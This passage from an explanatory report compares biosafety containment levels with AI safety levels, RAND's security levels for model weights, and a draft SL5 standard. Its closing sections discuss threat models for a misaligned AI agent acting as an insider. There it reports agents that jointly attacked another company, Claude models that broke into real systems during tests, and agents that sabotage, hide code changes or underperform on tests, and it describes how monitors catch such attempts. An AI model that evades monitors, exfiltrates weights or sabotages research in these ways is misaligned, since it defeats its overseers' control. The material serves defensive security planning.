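The most likely explanation is that conditions around the virus changed. WHO's manual lists a susceptible population and a lack of vaccines or treatments among the factors that make an accident worse. By late 2024, the population was much less susceptible than in March 2020, and vaccines and treatments were much more available. A containment level chosen in 2020 could therefore have been reasonable then and excessive by 2024. CDC warns laboratories not to apply the new advice to other coronaviruses, for which those improvements may not exist.

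### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

Earlier editions of the WHO manual classified microbes by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. WHO concluded that this had encouraged the belief that a microbe's risk group determined the biosafety level needed to handle it. In the fourth edition, WHO asks each laboratory to assess the risk of its own work, considering factors such as the procedure and the competence of the staff.

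The laboratory first estimates how likely an exposure or release would be and how serious the consequences could be. Together, these estimates give the initial risk, before any safeguards. If that risk is higher than the laboratory has decided to accept, it adds safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It repeats this until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the work.

Three sets of safeguards replace the four levels. Core requirements, such as good technique and trained staff, apply to all work and are enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. Heightened control measures, such as a cabinet that captures aerosols, are added to address a particular hazard. Maximum containment measures are for the rare work where a release could be catastrophic. These examples from the manual mostly concern a treatable microbe that spreads through the air and can infect in small doses.

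| Procedure | Initial risk | Safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sample | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Preparing a sample for the microscope | Low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing the microbe on solid material to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements plus, for example, respiratory protection | Low |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres to study the strain | High | Core requirements plus, for example, a safety cabinet | Low or medium |
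| Growing more than 10 litres for an animal study | High | Core requirements plus, for example, a safety cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
| Such work on a microbe eradicated worldwide | Very high | Maximum containment measures | Medium |

The middle rows show how choosing individual precautions differs from using fixed levels. A laboratory can add a cabinet because its procedure creates an aerosol, without adopting every other feature of BSL-3.

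WHO's reasoning is based partly on a review of recent laboratory infections, which found that human factors caused more of them than equipment failures did, and accounted for most of the total. WHO concludes in its manual that even the best-engineered laboratory is only as good as its least competent worker. If that is right, a laboratory that spends its money on ventilation and cuts back on training has protected itself against the less common cause of infection.

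Cost is the other main reason. WHO wants countries to have laboratories that they can afford to run as well as build, and it said when it announced the new edition that flexibility allows better use of limited resources. Participants in a workshop described in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* objected in 2015 that predetermined standards reflected the outlook of rich countries and were "neither achievable nor sustainable" in poorer ones. Cost also affects safety. An elaborate laboratory whose owner can't maintain it may be more dangerous than a simple one in good repair, since the manual lists unreliable electricity, dilapidated buildings and malfunctioning equipment among the things that make accidents more likely.

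Extra safeguards can also do harm when they work as intended. WHO gives the example of several layers of protective clothing, which can make a worker clumsier and be hard to remove without contamination. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project by WHO and two partner organisations, adds that unnecessary measures can overburden and distract staff. It finds gaps in the evidence for laboratory safety measures, so it is often unclear which ones are unnecessary.

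Records of past infections can sometimes settle which containment level is needed. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* uses them to challenge the blanket rule that laboratories should treat the bacteria behind these two diseases as group 3 organisms and do all infectious work at BSL-3. It argues that the early stages of growing the bacteria, which involve small volumes at low concentration, are safe enough in a cabinet at BSL-2, with group 3 clothing and practices where warranted. Herley's argument that experience never exposes overspecification is weaker here than in computer security, because laboratories know roughly how often people handle a microbe and how often someone falls ill, and a microbe, unlike a human attacker, doesn't select targets by how well they are protected.

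### The case for fixed levels

Fixed levels are much simpler to use. "BSL-3" means roughly the same requirements to the architect, the scientist and the safety officer, and a laboratory can order a building to that standard before it knows every experiment it will run. Fixed levels are also much easier to inspect than a judgement that an accident is "unlikely", because someone can count the doors and measure the airflow. Laboratories at BSL-3 and BSL-4 test their facilities every year, according to Potts in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*.

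The judgement of likelihood can decide which measures a laboratory needs. On WHO's scale, an accident with moderate consequences is a medium risk if it is "possible", and the laboratory needs heightened control measures. If the assessor writes "unlikely" instead, the risk is low and core requirements will usually do. An assessor whose employer can't afford a new cabinet therefore has a reason to write "unlikely". WHO warns against something similar when it tells laboratories not to raise the level of acceptable risk as a substitute for paying for protection. A fixed rule, such as a requirement for two sets of doors, leaves less room for this because it depends less on the assessor's judgement.

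Reformers have kept the levels for some purposes. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the agency's biosafety guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research". The draft takes a risk-based approach, but NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) still uses BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4 to determine which incidents laboratories must report. A reporting rule has to apply in the same way in every laboratory, and a local risk assessment can't guarantee that.

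The American manual's compromise is probably the most useful for other fields. It keeps a small number of standard packages and uses an assessment of the work to choose between them. WHO's scheme also has core requirements that apply everywhere, but it becomes less standardised as the danger grows. It has no universal list for maximum containment and leaves those measures to international experts, who consider each case. The IAEA similarly advises prescriptive rules for lesser targets and a full design basis threat for the worst ones.

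### Anthropic's AI safety levels

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, introduced AI safety levels, or ASLs, "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. They appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about when it would train and release more capable models. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help.

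Each level had two sets of safeguards. Deployment measures dealt with harm from using a model. Containment measures dealt with harm that could follow from merely possessing one, if someone stole it or it escaped during internal use. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities were about to outstrip its containment measures. That promise is the most valuable idea Anthropic took from biology, where a laboratory is supposed to have a suitable room before it receives a microbe.

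The confusion between a microbe's risk and a laboratory's containment level also carried over to AI safety levels. A footnote in Anthropic's policy said that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safeguards, but that people might also use it for a model that needed them. A later version named the two ideas separately. A "Capability Threshold" determines when a model needs stronger protection, much as a risk group describes a microbe, and "Required Safeguards" specify the protection.

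The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to lower a model's level. A model that needed ASL-3 might later need only ASL-2 if society's defences against biological or computer attacks improved, much as the advice on growing SARS-CoV-2 became less strict. Anthropic sensibly ruled out lowering a level on the grounds that a competitor had released something equally dangerous, since every company could then use the others as an excuse.

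Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in the analogy, which is that the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the next level and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. When biologists face a new disease, WHO advises them to treat every specimen as potentially infectious while collecting data on severity and transmission. They can collect those data from patients, but AI developers can't collect data from a model that nobody has trained.

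### Where the analogy fails

Microbes evolve, but they can't inspect a particular building and plan a way out, for example by noticing that one door closes slowly and waiting until the night shift. A thief can do this, and an AI system might.

This changes the calculation as well as the list of safeguards. Suppose a hypothetical container has a main route out, which fails to stop a leak once in 10,000 times, and an obscure route, which fails half the time. Accidents happen along the obscure route only once in 1,000 times. The chance that an accident leads to a release is the average over both routes:

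(0.999 × 0.0001) + (0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0006.

The accident risk is about 6 in 10,000, which may be acceptable. A thief who has studied the container will always choose the obscure route and has a 0.5 chance of success. Improving the main route until it never failed would reduce the accident risk slightly but make no difference to the thief. A designer can work with averages when guarding against accidents, but has to plan for the weakest route when guarding against a thief, as nuclear operators do.

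An adversary can also choose when to act. If an alarm is out of service for one hour a week, only about 0.6 per cent of randomly timed accidents will happen during that hour, but a thief who knows the schedule can make every attempt then. Tests are also less informative when the threat can recognise them. Air that flows inwards during an annual inspection will usually flow inwards the next day, but an AI system that could recognise an inspection might behave differently afterwards.

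Anthropic's policy had already departed from biology by specifying which attackers to defend against. At ASL-2, it aimed to protect the company's models against opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, it aimed to make theft unlikely for attackers without a state's backing and significantly expensive for states. These aims amount to a short design basis threat, which BSL-3 lacks.

The lesson about procedures does carry over to AI. The same model poses different risks when it summarises documents on a computer with no network connection and when it has administrator rights over a company's servers, just as the same virus poses different risks in a test sample and in a large culture. A developer that assigned safeguards based on the model alone would repeat the mistake of assigning BSL-3 to every group 3 microbe.

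Laboratory biosecurity is the closer parallel for theft. Inward airflow and showers don't stop a technician from stealing a vial, so WHO's manual addresses that risk through inventories, control of information, staff checks and physical security. A developer protecting model weights needs similar safeguards.

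## Which attackers threaten AI model weights, and what would stop each of them?

Inventories, staff checks and locked rooms stop some thieves but not others, so a developer has to know which thieves it is planning for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the vocabulary now in use. It sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and protection into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level is the protection needed to stop attackers at the operational capacity with the same number.

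RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The study considered only theft, copying or imitation of weights, partly because a thief who has the weights needs little more than modest computing power and some knowledge of how the model is built. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and possibly two, had already leaked irreversibly.

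### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by a typical operation against one target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, or skilled groups that aren't trying hard |
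| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and a state's infrastructure | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for the few targets they want most |

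The OC classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two of them. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities. A company therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its weights as well as whether that state is hostile.

The budgets are easy to misread because they exclude what the attacker already owns. Analysts often estimate the cost of an attack as if it had to be developed from nothing. RAND warns that one more operation costs far less than that for a state that built its tools years ago and uses them repeatedly.

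RAND also deliberately simplifies by putting all attackers on a single scale, where each class can do everything the classes below it can. The curious employee and the criminal group in the earlier example called for different safeguards, but both would fall in OC3 (the employee at the less capable end), because RAND judges that defending robustly against insiders costs about as much as defending against organised crime. SL3 contains the measures for both. A company worried only about its own staff would therefore buy some protection it doesn't need, and RAND encourages readers to adapt the levels in such cases.

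### Thirty-eight routes and a score for each

RAND then listed 38 ways someone might steal weights. It included a method if it found evidence of a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

| Group | Routes | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software |
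| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Someone else's login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Faults in the system that checks permissions |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfigured systems or less secure copies |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Weaknesses in AI software, or the model's own answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or a way into a disconnected network |
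| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting to the equipment, by stealth or by force |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribed, threatened or planted staff |

The groups are mostly independent of one another, so a company has to defend against each of them separately.

The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score estimates the chance that a single operation could use the route successfully against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft usually combines several routes. The score also reflects the attacker's willingness to use the route, so a state that could seize a data centre by force but would not risk the retaliation should get a low score.

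A measure that blocks an attack route belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that route. If a route scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five classes, the measure that blocks it first appears in SL4, because OC4 is the first class to score above 1. RAND found eight routes that were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and its own staff can leave out measures that address only those eight routes.

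The rule is cautious, since any score above the minimum is enough to include a measure. Each score reflects the ability of the class member who is best at that route. In OC3, that might be an insider for one route and a criminal group for the next, so a full column of OC3 scores may not match any single attacker. The IAEA gives a similar example when it warns against taking the highest value of every attribute. Mixing attackers in one column does no harm when a company is choosing measures, because it has to stop both attackers anyway, but it would mislead someone who combined the scores to estimate the chance of a complete theft.

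The scores also apply to a single attempt. If a route works 5 per cent of the time and ten independent operations try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

RAND used judgment in applying its rule. It added measures so that one failure would not expose the weights, and it revised the packages over several rounds with the experts. Like the biosafety levels, the packages are cumulative and a manager can request one by number, but each level is defined by a named attacker.

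### What each level adds

SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as limiting access to staff who need it, logging that access, encrypting the weights and requiring a second proof of identity at login. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because in-house ones are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix old ones.

SL2 applies good practice everywhere, because an opportunist exploits whichever weakness is easiest. The company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, issues physical security keys and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

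At SL3, the company stops relying on the loyalty of its staff. Even authorised users must work through restricted interfaces and can't open and copy the weights file directly. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Two people must approve any change to sensitive code. These measures also help against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, which is partly why RAND could put such different attackers in one class.

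At SL4, the company has to enforce its most important limits in hardware, because states may know of many software flaws that the software's makers have not discovered. It keeps the weights on physically separate equipment, bans phones nearby and caps the rate at which data can leave. It also delays changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to notice and block a malicious one. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read.

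At SL5, the company disconnects the weights from the outside world, either by keeping them on a completely isolated network or by sealing them in a specialised hardware module that can run and adjust the model but can't output its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works with the system alone. RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve this, and that it would probably take help from national security agencies. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the first four levels. A system at one of those levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers.

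| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for security updates on staff devices | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | One week | Two days, if critical | As SL3 | As SL3 |
| Security team | Possibly one person | Someone qualified on call at all hours | At least 24 people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people or more | As SL4 |
| Independent layers of security | No requirement | No requirement | 2 | 4 | 8 |

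A layer is independent if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each independent layer, a quarter of attempts would get through two layers, about 6 per cent through four and about 0.4 per cent through eight. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since they tend to share staff, suppliers and power. RAND therefore wants testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

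Companies don't usually publish their security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. This was an informal judgement from May 2025, and some companies' levels have probably changed since.

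The technology for the upper levels is unfinished. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what AI security most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. RAND had called for both in 2024. A national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage ranked first, and no company can supply that for itself.

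### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They argued over the details of SL3, some wanting slightly more protection and others slightly less. They disagreed about whether SL4 and SL5 made sense at all. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

If the first group is right, most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 would go to unnecessary protection. If the second is right, SL5 does little to stop the attacker it is meant to stop, though it might still stop lesser ones. RAND's averages fall between these positions, but they aren't necessarily correct. The feasibility scores have the same weakness, because experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed more about OC4 and OC5. Experts can study thousands of ordinary crimes, but they see few of the most advanced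 operations and can't always discuss the ones they know about.

How much the experts disagreed depended on the type of attack as well as the attacker. Their opinions varied little on conventional hacking but widely on physical access, supply chains and spies. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut this number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's restricted interfaces partly address the problem, since a researcher who can use the weights but not copy them is much less of a risk. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 are better read as a compromise between the two groups than as the result of a calculation.

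Experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each level than about which measures contributed most to security. That is a problem for a company with a limited budget, which needs to know what to buy first. Experts did agree overwhelmingly on the value of modern, well-built basic infrastructure, without which a security team can't see or control much, and on confidential computing as the next big step.

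RAND describes a "heated debate" among experts about limits on output. Some thought that slowing the connection would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work. Others thought it would cause severe disruption without stopping theft. Part of this disagreement can be settled with arithmetic.

### How slow should the connection be?

Model weights are unusually large compared with most secrets, such as passwords, lists of informants or chip designs, which can leave a building in seconds. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early public case for using their size as a defence. If a simple device limits how much data can leave the servers, the weights might stay safe even if an attacker controls everything behind the device. According to Rinberg, a researcher who works on the problem, Anthropic has adopted such limits.

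Suppose a model's weights occupy 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. If S is the size in bits and L is the limit in bits per second, a complete copy takes at least S / L seconds to leave. At 10 megabits per second, that is

(1.6 × 10¹³) / 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

At 100 kilobits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes about five years.

A thief may not need every bit of the file to end up with a useful model, though, so RAND advises companies to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the full file. The last column of the table is based on this assumption.

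| Limit | Data out per day | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1.1 terabytes | 1.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 gigabytes | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 1.1 gigabytes | 5.1 years | 185 days |
| 25 kilobits per second | 270 megabytes | 20 years | 2 years |

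Whether any of these times is long enough depends on the attacker's patience. RAND's OC1 attacker gives up after several days and its OC3 attacker after several months, while an OC4 operation lasts about a year. Using the smaller size, a company would need a limit of about 50 kilobits per second to hold out for a year and about 10 to hold out for five. (These figures are slightly cautious, since an attacker also spends part of the operation getting in.)

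Attackers can only wait so long, because models go out of date. RAND reported in 2026 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after five years (seven and a half halvings) a rival could train an equivalent model with about 1/180 of the original computing, and few thieves would still want the weights.

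The company may also catch the thief before the copy is complete. If it stops the theft after 30 days, a thief copying at 100 kilobits per second will have taken about 32 gigabytes, which is 1.6 per cent of the full file or 16 per cent of the effective size. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would have taken the whole file by then. Faster detection therefore lets a company tolerate a faster connection, while a company that doubts it can detect a theft at all needs a very slow one. RAND considered it unclear whether as little as 1 per cent of a model's weights would be any use to a thief, and expected that this assessment might change.

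A company can't set its limit on outgoing data below the amount it has to send its customers, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. They roughly estimate that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, which needs an average of 93 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could send out a 2-terabyte model in two days. One commenter on the paper suggested a range of 1 to 10 terabytes both for a model and for a data centre's daily output, so even in a favourable case the limit would delay the theft by days rather than years.

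Another commenter objected that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for a whole day. That is a good point, so the designer has to check two theft times. Let S be the size of the weights, L the capacity of the connection and U the ordinary traffic. A theft that used the entire connection would take S / L and would interrupt the service, so S / L needs to be longer than the company takes to notice and respond to an outage. A theft that used only the spare capacity would take S / (L − U) and might not interrupt it, so that time needs to be longer than the attacker is willing to wait.

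A busy service can meet the first condition fairly easily, but the second is very hard to meet. With a 2-terabyte model, 1 terabyte of ordinary traffic a day and an attacker who will wait two years, the spare capacity must stay below 2.7 gigabytes a day, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the traffic. Customers' demand varies far more than that between noon and midnight, so a fixed limit can't protect such a service from a patient attacker without monitoring. Compression also helps, because it lets the company send the same answers through a narrower connection. If the company could shrink its text to a tenth of the size, a theft using the whole connection would take 20 days instead of two.

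An internal research system is much easier to protect. If its users need to take out less than a gigabyte of results a day, a limit of 100 kilobits per second is enough, and copying 2 terabytes of weights would take five years even if the thief used the whole connection. This difference may explain some of the experts' disagreement, since a limit that hardly affects a research system would shut down a popular chatbot.

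RAND's suggestions fit the research case. For a 2-terabyte model, one option at SL3 allows 1 per cent of the weights to leave each year, or about 5 kilobits per second. SL4 allows 5 per cent, or about 25 kilobits per second, though RAND says the right threshold needs more research. The isolated network at SL5 has a fixed allowance of 50 gigabytes a month, which for this model is 30 per cent a year, six times the SL4 figure. The SL4 and SL5 allowances are equal only for a 12-terabyte model. SL5 compensates by requiring several people to review every transfer, but a fixed number of gigabytes is an odd choice because the protection depends on what share of the model can leave.

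Larger models take longer to steal when output is limited, so growth in model size has helped defenders. RAND concedes that output limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. Limits on the network also don't prevent somebody from carrying a copy out of the building.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND's 2026 report applies the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, and an engineer can explain some of them in a few sentences. A slow connection can hinder the theft of large weight files, but it can't stop someone from revealing an insight in conversation. Several participants in RAND's workshop mentioned leaks through remarks at parties.

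The new list has 44 routes in the same nine groups. Six are specific to insights, such as former employees taking their knowledge with them and people coaxing information out of staff in conversation. The participants judged several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, because those routes depend more on mistakes by the company than on the attacker's skill. A guarded server can't protect what researchers remember, so the main defence is to divide the knowledge, with fewer people knowing the whole of anything important as the level rises.

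A company can protect different assets at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A single level for the whole company would overprotect the insights or underprotect the weights.

The other comes from the framework's conditional form, which leaves each organisation to decide whether an insight is worth protecting. That is reasonable, because security experts can estimate what would stop a criminal group but have no special knowledge of whether a particular training technique justifies the expense. However, RAND's framework gives nobody the job of choosing which attacker to defend against, whereas in the nuclear system a regulator does this.

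The 20 participants again agreed about the lower levels and argued about the upper ones. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states. Each group may be describing the attacks it has seen. Supporters and critics of strict security largely agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would reduce productivity, but they disagreed about how much the secrets were worth.

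Both of RAND's reports stress security measures that take a long time to put in place. A company can change its password rules in an afternoon, but it needs years to build a shielded facility, vet a workforce or check a hardware supply chain. It may therefore have to start work on a high security level long before it knows whether that level will be needed.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 to deal with that problem. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, published in March 2026, and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

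The draft begins by describing its attacker, almost word for word as RAND describes OC5, as about 1,000 people with years to work and up to $1 billion. Its list of assets is longer than RAND's and adds research, software and the data going into and out of the models. Its aims are also broader, because Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and an attacker can tamper with a model without stealing anything.

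Their main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a company would get more income, or at least more advantage, from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. The example matters because the proposed network has no connection to the outside world. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5.

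This disconnected network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the few systems that need direct access to them. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in the enclaves. Researchers, and AI systems doing research, can try out new code in the wider network, where they can use the models without access to the weights. This division is sensible because it applies the strictest rules where the weights are and leaves the rest of the company some room to experiment.

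Each enclave has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as the final barrier if everything else fails. They say the limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and that a company must find other measures if this isn't true. They leave the right threshold as an open question and expect each company to set it according to the size of its models and its threat model. This is probably wiser than choosing one number for everyone, because the answer changes so much with those inputs.

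The limit also complicates training one model across several distant data centres, because an enclave has to fit in one facility and any transfer too large for its connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Companies might have to carry drives between sites every day, or might not be able to train this way at all. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against this attacker. If so, the restriction might be unnecessary.

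Private companies can't investigate their employees as governments can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. It also doesn't settle whether a company can provide much assurance by certifying its own secure facility, or whether the necessary chips will be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues say the best available methods for screening incoming data for content designed to corrupt a model are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

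The draft therefore specifies its attacker much more firmly than its defence. It is right to specify the attacker first, but a company that followed version 0.1 in full could not yet claim to have stopped an OC5 operation. The draft's definition of an insider also includes a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. It leaves the measures specific to that threat for a later version.

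## What should be assumed when the threat is the AI system itself?

The SL5 draft counts a misaligned AI model as an insider but leaves the measures against one for later. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider" when they choose control measures. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent.

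The comparison suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using other tools. A company gives an agent a login, permissions and a reason to work near valuable files. The important question is how much harm the agent could do with the access it already has.

### How an AI agent differs from a human insider

If a company runs 5,000 copies of one model, they all share the same weights, so a fault that shows up in one copy is probably present in the rest. A dishonest engineer on a staff of 5,000, by contrast, has to work among mostly honest colleagues. Shared faults weaken any rule that requires two approvals, since the rule only works if the second approver might refuse when the first agrees.

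Agents also work fast. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked another company less than three days after their first contact. A human conspiracy of that size would need months to recruit its members, and one of them would probably reveal the plan.

Besides testing the model before giving it any access, the developer can replay a situation with one fact changed to investigate why the model acted as it did, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. Anthropic did this after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One innocent explanation was that the models thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

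Even so, an AI system's motives are harder to identify than a human's. Thieves act for money, for revenge or under threat, so investigators know what to look for. An AI system's aims are a by-product of training. Nobody wrote them down, and the system's own account may be wrong.

### A threat model for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to write and test software, including the software for its safety research. Its assets are the model weights and the safety research. It wants to prevent a copy of the weights from leaving the company, and the agent from secretly altering the safety research or deliberately doing it badly.

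A company can take its list of harms from earlier work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, according to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. They include weak effort on safety research, hidden flaws in code, tampering with the data used to train later models, and a model copying itself outside the company.

The figures in this threat model are hypothetical.

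| Entry | What the company plans for | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Completes most software tasks that take a skilled engineer two days; can find and use some software flaws | Measured, with a margin for hidden ability and for the next model |
| Permissions | Can read most of the company's code, propose changes and run programs on an isolated network; can't open the weights file | Chosen by the company, which must check that the real settings match |
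| Knowledge of the safeguards | Knows how they work, but not the secret keys or which pieces of work people will inspect | Mostly assumed |
| Coordination | Up to 5,000 copies at once, doing 100,000 tasks a day; copies may find ways to communicate and may cooperate | Numbers measured; cooperation tested where possible and otherwise assumed |
| Persistence | One run lasts up to three days, but later copies can continue from notes that earlier ones left | Length of runs measured; willingness to continue assumed |
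| Possible aims | Completing its task by any means; helping other copies; weakening human oversight | The first two observed in similar systems; the third assumed |
| Exclusions | No human accomplice who understands the plan, though the agent may trick staff | Assumed |
| Required confidence | At most one chance in 100 that a copy of the weights leaves within a year | Chosen by the company |

The permissions listed in a threat model can be wrong even though the company sets them. In the incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, a test environment run by another organisation had an open internet connection by mistake, although the model had been told in its instructions that there was none. A threat model copied from those instructions would have omitted internet access.

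Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, nevertheless recommend starting with this part of the problem. They consider both the abilities and the tendencies that could lead to a loss of control too poorly understood to build on, so they look at where a system works, what it could affect there and what it has permission to do. A company can limit all three without settling any argument about motive. Stix and colleagues also expect that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, so the example excludes willing accomplices but includes staff who don't realise they are helping.

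The entry on knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It also has a practical basis, because a coding agent may have read the safeguards' source code and may have written some of it.

Testing a model gives only a lower limit on its abilities. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, may have had poor instructions or may not have tried. Abilities also grow from one model to the next, so Shah and colleagues plan for those that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. They say their approach doesn't need to withstand arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect progress without large, sudden jumps. If that expectation is wrong, the margin in the first row is too small.

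An AI system's aims are the hardest part of the threat to measure, and the best researchers can do is count actions that would reveal them. Anthropic has published simulated case studies in which agents alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript, so that developers can measure similar failures. Developers can then replace "might work against us" with a rate, but the rate is measured in those scenarios, and someone has to judge how closely real work resembles them.

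### Three arguments that the agent is safe enough

A developer can argue that the agent is unable to cause the harm, that the safeguards would stop it, or that it has no tendency to try. Each argument is a claim that one term in this product is very small:

P(harm) = P(it tries) × P(it is able, if it tries) × P(the safeguards fail, if it tries and is able).

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report models the risk from each of several kinds of misalignment as a product of three terms. If one term is truly close to zero, the developer hardly needs to know the others.

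The simplest argument against adding safeguards is that tests show the model lacks a dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues describe this argument for misuse by humans. It also works for a misaligned system, as long as the system isn't deliberately underperforming on the tests. The argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, and it is weaker for groups of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the OpenAI agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Testing one copy at a time would have understated what the agents could do together.

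If the agent can cause the harm, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop it. The August report argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where the company is watching, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then prevent serious harm. If the monitoring detects each attempt with a probability of only 0.2, the chance that it misses 20 attempts in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

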